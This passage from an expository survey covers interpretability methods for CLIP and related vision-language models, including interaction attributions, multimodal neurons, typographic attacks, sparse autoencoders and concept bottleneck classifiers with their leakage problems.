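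| Method | CLIP, one object | CLIP, four objects | MetaCLIP 2, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP, extended to pairs | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| GAME, extended to pairs | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With four objects, Grad-ECLIP does no better than chance. This is expected, because a heatmap doesn't pair words with patches. The more useful result is that adding these pairs takes little computation. The extended methods hide some of the caption's words, compute the heatmap again, and use Shapley values to work out how much each word contributed to the brightness of each patch. A caption of four tokens has only 16 combinations of hidden and visible tokens, so 16 heatmaps are enough. However, the extended methods inherit any fault in the original heatmap, and the game rewards an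 explanation for matching words to the right objects whether or not the model did so itself.

In a photograph of something hanging between two parking meters, the strongest interaction FIxLIP found was between the text token "doll" and a patch with the word "dollar" printed on it. An ordinary heatmap would have shown a bright spot on a parking meter, which a viewer might have taken for a response to the words "parking meters" in the caption. Knowing the pair, the viewer can test whether CLIP matched "doll" to the printed word by covering the print or replacing "doll" with another word.

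### FIxLIP on medical images

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on medical images and captions. Medical terms cause a problem because the model splits them into tokens that don't carry the term's meaning on their own. For example, "saddle embolus", a large clot in the arteries of the lungs, becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding only "dle" leaves the unrelated word "sad" in the caption.

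Rymarski and colleagues use a program that analyses grammar to group tokens into phrases, and treat each phrase as one player. On short captions, this raised the gap between insertion and deletion from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain considering how much the results varied between images. On captions of more than 30 words, separate tokens did slightly better. The researchers suggest that separate tokens captured the model's scattered attention to adverbs and background noise, which grouping is meant to leave out. But if BiomedCLIP responds to adverbs, a faithful explanation should include them, even if a doctor finds them distracting. The 50,000 partly hidden inputs they used may also have been too few for so many tokens.

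The maps showed that BiomedCLIP, like PubMedCLIP, responds to marks people have added to the images. In a breast scan with an arrow pointing at a nodule, the arrow contributed more to the match with "nodule" than the nodule itself. Turning a liver scan upside down lowered its similarity score from 0.46 to 0.31, and the printed numbers became the main contributors. These are single images chosen to probe the model, so they don't show how often BiomedCLIP relies on such marks. Erasing the arrows from a few hundred scans and scoring them again would show how often it relies on arrows.

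## Finding the concepts CLIP uses internally

Attributions show which part of the input mattered, but not what CLIP recognised there. If an attribution map highlights a banana, for example, CLIP may have used the fruit's colour, its shape or the sticker on its skin. To find out, researchers look inside the image encoder for values that rise whenever a certain thing appears in a picture, whether as a photograph, a drawing or a written word.

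### Looking at one neuron at a time

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began with the smallest unit, the single neuron. They concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model with the older, convolutional type of image encoder. Its last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons, each a feature map like those that Kauffmann and colleagues removed to repair the truck classifier.

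Researchers had two main tools for finding what a neuron in CLIP responds to. The first is to run a large collection of pictures through the image encoder and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. The second, *feature visualization*, makes a new picture by computing the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeating this many times. A synthetic picture can sometimes show which of two properties the neuron responds to when they always occur together in real pictures, such as a beach and a blue sky. But if the neuron responds to several things, the synthetic picture may show only one of them or an unreadable mixture.

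Neuron 244 responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". Similarly, neuroscientists reported in 2005 that they had found human neurons that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh and colleagues call such neurons *multimodal*. CLIP's image encoder recognizes the word in the picture without using the text encoder.

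The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the 76% is 64% to 88%), and the researchers relied on their own impressions, so the figure measures how plausible their interpretations seemed to them.

Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can also give a misleading picture of it. One neuron responded most to the word "Ghana". Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated it to different degrees, without knowing how strongly each one did. The strongest activations typically came from flags and country names, but the medium activations, which are far more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity.

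### Attacks with pen and paper

One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". A classifier built on CLIP that uses this neuron might therefore label a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank if someone writes dollar signs on it. Goh and colleagues tested this kind of *typographic attack* on a linear classifier built on CLIP by printing a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier then gave the intended wrong answer.

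| Printed text | Intended answer | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

In one example, CLIP gave a photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being a chihuahua, the highest of any class. With "pizza" printed on the photograph, the probability of pizza was 83.7% and that of chihuahua 1.5%. CLIP classified a meerkat with "iPod" printed on it as an iPod with 95.5% probability. Handwriting on a piece of paper often caused misclassification too, so an attacker needs no access to the model.

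The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons sensitive to text, and "pizza", "iPod" and "shark" by trying out the names of ImageNet classes. The first three are better evidence for the neuron explanations, because the researchers used those explanations to make predictions that came true. Trying class names would never have turned up "$$$". But the experiment changed the image and not the neuron, so it doesn't prove that the effect came through the piggy-bank neuron.

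The probabilities also need careful interpretation. A web caption for a meerkat covered in the word "iPod" might well mention the word, and the classifier had no option such as "a meerkat with writing on it". The embedding may still contain plenty of information about the meerkat, but a shop that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories could end up with the wrong label anyway.

### Offensive associations

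In its announcement of the study, OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responded to Latin America, and a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

One neuron's response might be a coincidence, so Goh and colleagues also compared activations across the whole layer. They fed the encoder pictures of written words and subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words from each word's activations. The cosine between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, higher than between "Terrorist" and any other word that didn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine of about 0.98, but mainly because both pictures show black letters on a white background. Abid, Farooqi and Zou found a similar association in GPT-3's continuations.

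Builders can use a list of such neurons to come up with subgroup tests they might not have thought of. But the presence of such a neuron doesn't prove that a downstream classifier discriminates. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for hate speech could even help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

### The missing San Francisco neuron

When OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often recognise that a picture was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and the city did not seem to be a combination of neurons for things like "California" and "city" either. Some other concepts are combinations of this kind. For example, the neurons that contributed most to "jealous" were one for success and one for grumpiness.

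OpenAI suspected that CLIP represents San Francisco as a *direction*, a pattern of values across many neurons. An invented example with two neurons and three kinds of postcard shows how this could work.

| Card | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1 | 0 |
| Market | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Church | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for markets and churches, and neither neuron stands for markets alone. But multiplying a card's two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the products gives 1 for a market and −0.5 for the other two kinds of card. "Market" is therefore a direction that combines both neurons' values, so a search through single neurons can't find it.

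Two neurons hold three concepts here, which works as long as few concepts appear at once. Hundreds of neurons can hold many thousands of directions that overlap only slightly. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks use these directions to represent more concepts than they have neurons. That would also explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One of CLIP's neurons responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, though that may be because the words start with the same letters. If the hypothesis is right, a neuron's value mixes parts of many concepts, so researchers need a way to find the directions instead of studying single neurons.

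### Splitting the embedding among attention heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the way a vision transformer builds its output. Each layer adds its result to the class token instead of replacing it. The final class token is therefore a sum, and so is the image embedding:

image embedding = P z₀ + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P mₗ

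Here z₀ is the class token's starting value, aₗ is what the attention step in layer l added to it, and mₗ is what the feed-forward step added. P is the matrix that turns the class token into the embedding. Attention runs as several parallel calculations, called *heads*, and each head collects information from every patch. The middle sum therefore splits further:

Σₗ P aₗ = Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ cₗₕᵢ

where cₗₕᵢ is the contribution of patch i through head h in layer l. (A rescaling step before P complicates the formula slightly, and Gandelsman and colleagues account for it.)

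Each contribution has as many entries as a caption's embedding, so the dot product of the two shows how much that contribution adds to the similarity score. In a hypothetical example, a score of 0.27 might consist of 0.14 from a head that responds to shapes, 0.09 from one that responds to letters, and 0.04 from everything else.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over many images, which removes whatever is specific to a single image. They used OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP models that other researchers trained on public data. In its ViT-L model, replacing all the feed-forward terms lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had much effect on accuracy.

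They then described each of the 64 heads in those four layers using TextSpan, which starts from 3,498 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. For each sentence, it multiplies the sentence's embedding by the head's output for many images and measures how much the result varies between images. It keeps the sentence with the largest variation, removes that sentence's direction from the head's outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats. The first sentences chosen for a head often shared a theme.

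| Head | Some of its leading descriptions | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" | Shapes |
| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | Letters |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" | Places |

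When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only 60 text directions per head and averaged everything else, accuracy was still 72.8%. The places head seems to represent many places as different directions in its output. This may help explain why OpenAI's search for San Francisco failed, although OpenAI searched a different model.

Gandelsman and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, to test whether these descriptions are good enough to repair the model. Classifiers tend to mistake a water bird on land for a land bird, or a land bird on water for a water bird. The researchers picked out the heads whose descriptions concerned places or scenery and replaced their contributions with averages, without changing any weights. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy.

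| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The result for ViT-L/14 is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something the model uses, since removing the named heads helped far more than removing random ones. But random removal accounts for 10 of the 25 points, and the largest model gained only 6 points in total. Perhaps information about backgrounds is spread over more heads in that model, or the descriptions missed some of the relevant heads.

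Adding up the contributions patch by patch instead of head by head gives a heatmap of what each patch passed to the class token. These heatmaps outlined objects in ImageNet photographs more accurately than those from Grad-CAM and five other methods.

The formula counts only what a layer adds directly to the class token. An early layer may do essential work that later layers pass on, but the formula attributes that work to the later layers. Many heads also had no clear theme. TextSpan can describe a head only with sentences from its list, so if the list has no sentence about printed marks on X-rays, no head will get that description.

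### Writing an embedding as a short list of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, decomposed CLIP's final embedding instead of studying its layers. SpLiCE tries to rebuild that embedding from the text embeddings of a few words or two-word phrases. The words and phrases come from a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases that remained after the researchers filtered the captions of a large web collection.

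CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from each word. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

‖C w − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

where z is the image embedding and column j of C is the embedding of word j. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second charges for every bit of weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer words. In practice, 5 to 20 words remain. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because it is hard to say what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

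This can work only if CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive. In a test of this, two pictures were placed in opposite corners of a blank image. The combined image's embedding was close to a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings, with weights of about 0.48 and 0.45 on ImageNet, but the match was far from perfect (a cosine similarity of 0.76).

SpLiCE is most useful for summarising a whole dataset. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while no comparable word was in the top 50 for "man". Bhalla and colleagues checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 women were in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In ImageNet, the word list for monarch butterflies included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the pictures they checked had purple flowers. Someone building a model could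 find these patterns before training it, without labels for flowers or clothing.

One can also delete a word by setting its weight to zero. When Bhalla and colleagues did this for "glasses" and "eyewear" in portraits of celebrities, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell from 97% to 96%. The remaining words must still have contained some information about glasses, since random guessing between two equally common answers would score 50%.

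The main weakness of SpLiCE is how much of each embedding it leaves out. Classification with the rebuilt embeddings was nearly as accurate as with the originals, but by cosine similarity, they were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from a vocabulary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly meaningless noise, but accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when they added the names of its classes, such as "red-breasted merganser", to the vocabulary, which suggests that some of the missing part has meaning. The word list explains a simplified copy of the embedding, so a classifier trained on the original may be using information that the copy lacks.

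### How a sparse autoencoder works

SpLiCE can find only concepts that somebody has put in its vocabulary. A *sparse autoencoder* learns its own directions from the model's activations. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations v into a much longer list of *features* f, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild v from them:

f = ReLU( E (v − b) )

v̂ = D f + b

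E and D are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column j of D is the direction that feature j stands for. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the *sparsity term*, penalises active features, which pushes the network to represent each input with few of them. Without it, the network could reconstruct v perfectly from features that people can't interpret. A common variant drops the sparsity term and keeps only the K largest features.

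The postcards show what happens. Suppose training has found the three directions for harbour, market and church, b is zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Card | v | Features (harbour, market, church) | v̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Harbour and market | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.43 | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

The autoencoder has turned two mixed values into three readable ones. On the second card, it identifies both concepts but recovers only half of each activation because their directions overlap.

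Nobody tells the autoencoder what a feature means. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, usually from the images that activate it most, which brings back the problem of the Ghana neuron. (Sparse autoencoders became popular through research on language models, where a feature's top examples are pieces of text.)

### How well the features match single concepts

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how consistently a feature responds to one concept. Their score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image encoder, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. They also showed people the images that most strongly activated each of two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People picked the feature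 with the higher score in 79% of cases, and in 93.5% when the two scores were far apart.

In each CLIP layer tested, the best ordinary neuron scored 0.01. The best feature from one type of autoencoder scored at least 0.82, even when the autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had neurons. In the autoencoder of that size for the last layer, about 90% of all features also scored higher than the original neurons. Part of the gap probably comes from sparsity itself, because an ordinary neuron has a nonzero value for every image, so its score averages over pairs of unrelated images. Typical scores rose as the autoencoder grew to four times the layer's size, then fell as it grew further.

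Clear features are only useful if together they still describe the activations. The reconstruction captured 67% of the variation in CLIP's activations with 20 active features per image and 31% with one, leaving the rest unexplained.

Explanations can also become too long to read. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on a smaller CLIP model. A single patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI.

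*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds the sparsity into CLIP's training, so the features belong to the model and not to a copy of its activations. The features respond to words as well as images, so researchers can name a feature after the words that activate it most. One feature responded to images of British money, buildings and food, and the words that activated it most were mostly names of cities. For most features, the words and images matched well.

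### Testing descriptions of features

The names *Sparse CLIP* gives features work for "dog" or "British", but many features concern details that have no common word. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) criticises the field for relying on hand-picked examples and on measures such as reconstruction error, which don't show whether a feature matches a concept.

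Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) devised a more direct test in *From Activation to Intervention*. They chose pairs of photographs that look alike overall but activate one feature to very different degrees. They then gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, an explanation of the feature and asked it to pick the photograph that activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for features of SigLIP 2, CLIP's successor.

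| Explanation of the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 59.8% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Images that activate it strongly | 61.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| The same, plus images that barely activate it | 67.9% | 69.4% | 73.5% |
| The same, plus edited images | 69.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |

Gu and colleagues made the edited images by raising or lowering one feature inside the encoder and using a separate network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The top images for one bird feature left it unclear whether the feature represented a pale tail, the tail's position or a bird in flight. When the researchers raised the feature, the tail turned white.

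Explaining a feature with a sentence worked worst in every column, and for birds and cars it was not much better than guessing. A description like "pale tail feathers" can sound right but fail to predict when the feature is active.

Researchers often grade such sentences with a *CLIP score*, the similarity CLIP computes between the sentence and the image regions that activate the feature. Gu and colleagues compared this score with their own test. They had the language model write sentences for 200 bird features, using four sets of evidence.

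| Evidence used to write the sentence | CLIP score | Correct picks using the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating images | 0.204 | 62.9% |
| The same, plus edited images | 0.202 | 64.7% |
| Strongly and barely activating images | 0.202 | 67.3% |
| All three | 0.202 | 67.1% |

The CLIP score hardly changed and was highest for the least useful sentences, so it would not have helped a researcher choose the better descriptions. The features came from DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions, but the score's weakness comes from CLIP, which Gu and colleagues think is unreliable for such fine details. The four sets of sentences also differed by less than 5 points on 1,000 pairs of photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how the score would handle a description that is plainly wrong.

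### Changing a feature and watching the output

A description that predicts when a feature is active doesn't show that anything downstream depends on the feature. Pach and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, which feeds images to a language model through CLIP's image encoder. They inserted a sparse autoencoder between the encoder and the language model, then set one feature to a chosen value for every patch without changing the language model. When given a blank white image and asked for a love poem, LLaVA wrote one. As they raised the value of a feature for pencils, the poem took on the attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. As they lowered a feature for knives, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries beside them.

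They repeated this with 1,000 features, asking LLaVA for a one-word description of the blank image. The average CLIP similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of image and class name scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. This test uses CLIP to score its own features, but the task is to recognise everyday things, which CLIP does much better than recognising the details of feathers.

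Most features don't have such a clear effect on CLIP's own answers. Joseph and colleagues raised features one at a time and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 (11%) shifted the probabilities strongly towards a word or a small group of words. The others had little effect or spread it over many words, perhaps because they work only in combination or because the vocabulary had no word for them. Features still gave much more control than neurons did. A quarter of the features from one layer gave control over about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of its neurons.

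The same team used features to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. They compared ImageNet photographs with and without printed words, picked out 495 features associated with the print, and set them to zero. Accuracy on three collections of attacked photographs rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. An earlier defence, which adds a learned token to the caption, did about as well, and the two together reached 88% on the third collection.

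On Waterbirds, removing the background features raised the worst group's accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. That accuracy reached 36.6% when Joseph and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 4 points for the other groups. Gandelsman and colleagues had gained 25 points by removing whole heads, though from a larger model with different training data. Unlike a printed word, a background fills most of a photograph and may involve too many features to remove cleanly.

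## Classifiers that decide through concepts written by GPT-3 and scored by CLIP

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that decides only from the scores of concepts named in advance, such as "a red head", whereas researchers who look for concepts inside CLIP try to name what they find in a finished model. Building a concept bottleneck used to take a lot of labelling. For CUB, a standard collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, crowd workers marked 312 attributes in the pictures. Since 2022, researchers have used GPT-3 to write the list of concepts and CLIP to score them.

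### One bird and three concepts

The builder asks GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each class. CLIP computes the similarity score between the photograph and each feature on the list. These scores all lie close together, so it helps to rescale each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A linear layer then adds up the evidence for each class c:

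score(c) = b_c + Σₖ W_cₖ zₖ

Here zₖ is the rescaled score of concept k, W_cₖ is its weight for class c, and b_c is a constant. Training on labelled photographs sets the weights and constants.

In this invented example, b_c is zero for all classes. CLIP gives the photograph a score of 0.27 for "a red head". The average score for that concept is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the rescaled score is 2.

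| Concept | CLIP score | Rescaled | Red-headed woodpecker | Downy woodpecker | Rose-breasted grosbeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | 0.27 | 2 | 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| a rosy breast | 0.19 | −1 | −0.5 × −1 = 0.5 | −0.4 × −1 = 0.4 | 1.4 × −1 = −1.4 |
| a chisel-shaped bill | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 | −0.7 × 1 = −0.7 |
| Total | | | 4.1 | 2.2 | −1.7 |

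The classifier picks the red-headed woodpecker, mainly because of the red head. The missing rosy breast also helps, since a negative weight times a negative score is positive. A birdwatcher who sees that the head is brown can set that score to 0. The totals become 1.1, 1.6 and −2.1, and the answer changes to the downy woodpecker. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows a real decision with the same two reasons, a red head and no rosy breast.

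### Three designs and their accuracy

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, left out the trained weights and simply averaged:

s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over all d in D(c)

D(c) is GPT-3's list of descriptions for class c, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between photograph x and a sentence such as "hen, which has a beak". The sentence includes the class name because the meaning of a description can depend on the class. For example, a "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant.

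*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which removes the class names and trains the weights. LaBo collects 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, cuts them into short phrases, and keeps 50 per class that fit few other classes and together cover most of what GPT-3 wrote.

Oikarinen and colleagues designed their label-free concept bottleneck to also work with image encoders other than CLIP. CLIP scores the training images for every concept, and a new layer on top of the other encoder learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores. The final layer has only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

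| Concept classifier | Compared with | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick | CLIP with class names, no training | 63.5% against 63.1% | 75.0% against 71.6% |
| LaBo | Linear layer on CLIP | 81.9% against 84.5% | 84.0% against 83.9% |
| Label-free | Ordinary network without concepts | 74.3% against 76.7% | 72.0% against 76.1% |

The first two rows use the same type of CLIP encoder, and the third uses older networks trained on labelled images. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried their method with CLIP as the encoder, and it reached 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR100, compared with 70.1% for a linear layer on CLIP.

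LaBo did best against a linear layer when labels were scarce. With one labelled image per class, it averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for the linear layer. The linear layer is a weak baseline here, because with so few labels it usually does worse than CLIP's captions alone. With all the training images, LaBo scored 85.7%, slightly below the linear layer's 87.4%.

Builders can also read the lists and correct them. GPT-3 mostly described the groom at a wedding as wearing a tuxedo. When Menon and Vondrick added clothing such as the dashiki and the kimono, the classifier recognised weddings from other cultures much better. It is just as easy to see that GPT-3 described a wasp for "Vespa", which means the scooter in ImageNet, because *vespa* is Italian for wasp.

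### Random words in place of descriptions

Menon and Vondrick call their classifier "explainable by construction" because anyone can see which descriptions scored highly. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the descriptions caused the gain in accuracy. Its method, WaffleCLIP, replaces each description with random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), so CLIP compares a photograph with sentences like "A photo of a hen, which has jmhj, !J#m."

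| What follows the class name | Average over eight datasets | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% | 52.5% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.0% | 52.5% |

Random text did as well as GPT-3's descriptions. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over many slightly different sentences, as Radford and colleagues had done with their templates. Menon and Vondrick reported a gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet for this encoder, but they had compared their method with bare class names. With "A photo of a" in front of the names, the gain was 1.1 points.

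The last row of the table is evidence that CLIP does respond to the descriptions. Swapping lists between classes lowered average accuracy below that of CLIP without descriptions, and on satellite images accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.6%. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more predictions than random text did, correcting some and making others wrong. But swapping lists made no difference to accuracy on birds, even though the classifier then looked for a pelican's features under the name of a woodpecker.

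These results undermine the argument that, because accuracy went up, CLIP must be recognising the features described. Every sentence contains the class name, so a high score for "hen, which has a beak" may be due almost entirely to the word "hen". The descriptions may still play a part in a given decision.

### How concept scores leak

LaBo avoids that problem by removing the class names, but it has another, called *leakage*. The concept scores carry information about the class that isn't in the concepts' names, and the linear layer learns to use it.

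The simplest form of leakage follows from the algebra. Suppose CLIP's embedding had only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and an ordinary linear layer recognised woodpeckers with the score 2x₁ − x₂. A builder now adds a bottleneck with two absurd concepts, "pizza" with the text embedding (0.6, 0.8) and "ladder" with (0.8, −0.6). The concept scores are

pizza = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

ladder = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

and the new linear layer can learn

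0.4 × pizza + 2.2 × ladder = 2x₁ − x₂

This classifier is identical to the original, so it recognises woodpeckers equally well, but its explanation is that they look like ladders. The same method works for an embedding with 768 entries if at least 768 concepts have text embeddings that point in sufficiently different directions, because the concept scores then contain all the information in the image embedding, whatever the concepts are called.

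In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that, with 512 concepts, random combinations of one to five English words classified birds as accurately as attributes written by GPT-3. With 64, the accuracy of the random words dropped sharply.

LaBo has 10,000 concepts for the 200 bird species and 50,000 for ImageNet. It allows only positive weights, so it can't copy every linear layer exactly, but its accuracy is also a poor measure of its concepts. Yang and colleagues had a much smaller version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, write the concepts. ImageNet accuracy fell from 51.1% to 43.1% with one labelled image per class, but stayed at 84.0% with all the training images, so better descriptions no longer helped. Some of the concepts with the largest weights are also hard to explain as visible features. For the arctic tern,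 one of the top three is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. For "horse", in a dataset that also includes trucks, one of the top three is a "large bed in the back for carrying cargo".

Leakage can also occur within a single concept. The score for "a red head" may be slightly higher for one red-headed species than for another because of the wings or the background. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the usual training requires only that each internal value predict its concept, so the value can also carry other information. Its alternative, the Minimal CBM, adds the reverse requirement that the concept predict the value. Two red-headed birds should then get nearly the same value, whatever their wings look like. However, this training needs labels for which birds have red heads, and CLIP was supposed to replace that labelling.

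### Correct sums with unreliable scores

In the woodpecker example, the explanation is completely faithful to the last step. The red head contributed 3.0 of the 4.1 points, and changing its score changes the answer as predicted. But the table would look the same if CLIP had given "a red head" 0.27 because of red berries behind the bird, the general look of a woodpecker, or a printed caption. The explanation doesn't show how CLIP arrived at its scores, which takes most of the computation.

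Yang and colleagues checked whether people agreed with CLIP's scores. For each of 100 heavily weighted bird concepts, they took the ten photographs CLIP matched most closely and asked annotators which ones the concept described. The annotators accepted about 16% of the photographs. Some concepts may have been too technical for people who don't know birds, so the figure probably understates how well CLIP did. But annotators accepted 23% when the concepts were chosen at random from GPT-3's output. LaBo had selected concepts that separate the species well, and this selection led to concepts that matched the pictures less well.

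The label-free method did better in a similar check, perhaps because it discards concepts that its new layer reproduces badly. Crowd workers saw the ten images that most strongly activated a concept in the ImageNet classifier, and in 76% of ratings they agreed that the concept's name described the images. The figure was 65% for neurons of the original network that a CLIP-based method had named. As with CLIP's "Ghana" neuron, the images that activate a concept most strongly may not be typical of the others that activate it.

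Oikarinen and colleagues also show that correcting a wrong concept score can fix a prediction. Their classifier labelled a picture of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a rescaled score of 2.70. Setting that score to 0 gave the right answer. A user who can see the picture can make this correction, but can't tell from the explanation why the strainer scored so highly as a hat, so the classifier may make the same mistake with another strainer. The researchers acknowledge that the network is mostly a black box up to the concept layer.

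They had more success with errors in the final weights. They studied five wrong predictions and found ten weights to change. These edits corrected the predictions for 38 of the 50,000 validation images but introduced errors on 17 others.

### Fewer concepts per decision

The algebra of leakage suggests letting each decision use only a few concepts, which also makes the explanation short enough to read. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes LaBo's decisions as hard to explain because they involve so many concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed their limit on non-zero weights, ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.1%. But in an example with a poodle, the ten largest contributions then accounted for almost none of the decision, and the rest came from about 4,500 other concepts.

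Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed comparing classifiers only at the same average number of non-zero weights per class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, refined this by counting how many concepts contribute to each individual decision. They sort the contributions by size, |W_cₖ zₖ|, from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. In the woodpecker example, the two largest contributions make up 3.6 of 4.1, or 88%, so the count is three. The *number of contributing concepts* is the average of this count over all images and classes. A class can therefore use many concepts overall and still have a low count, as long as each image needs only a few of them.

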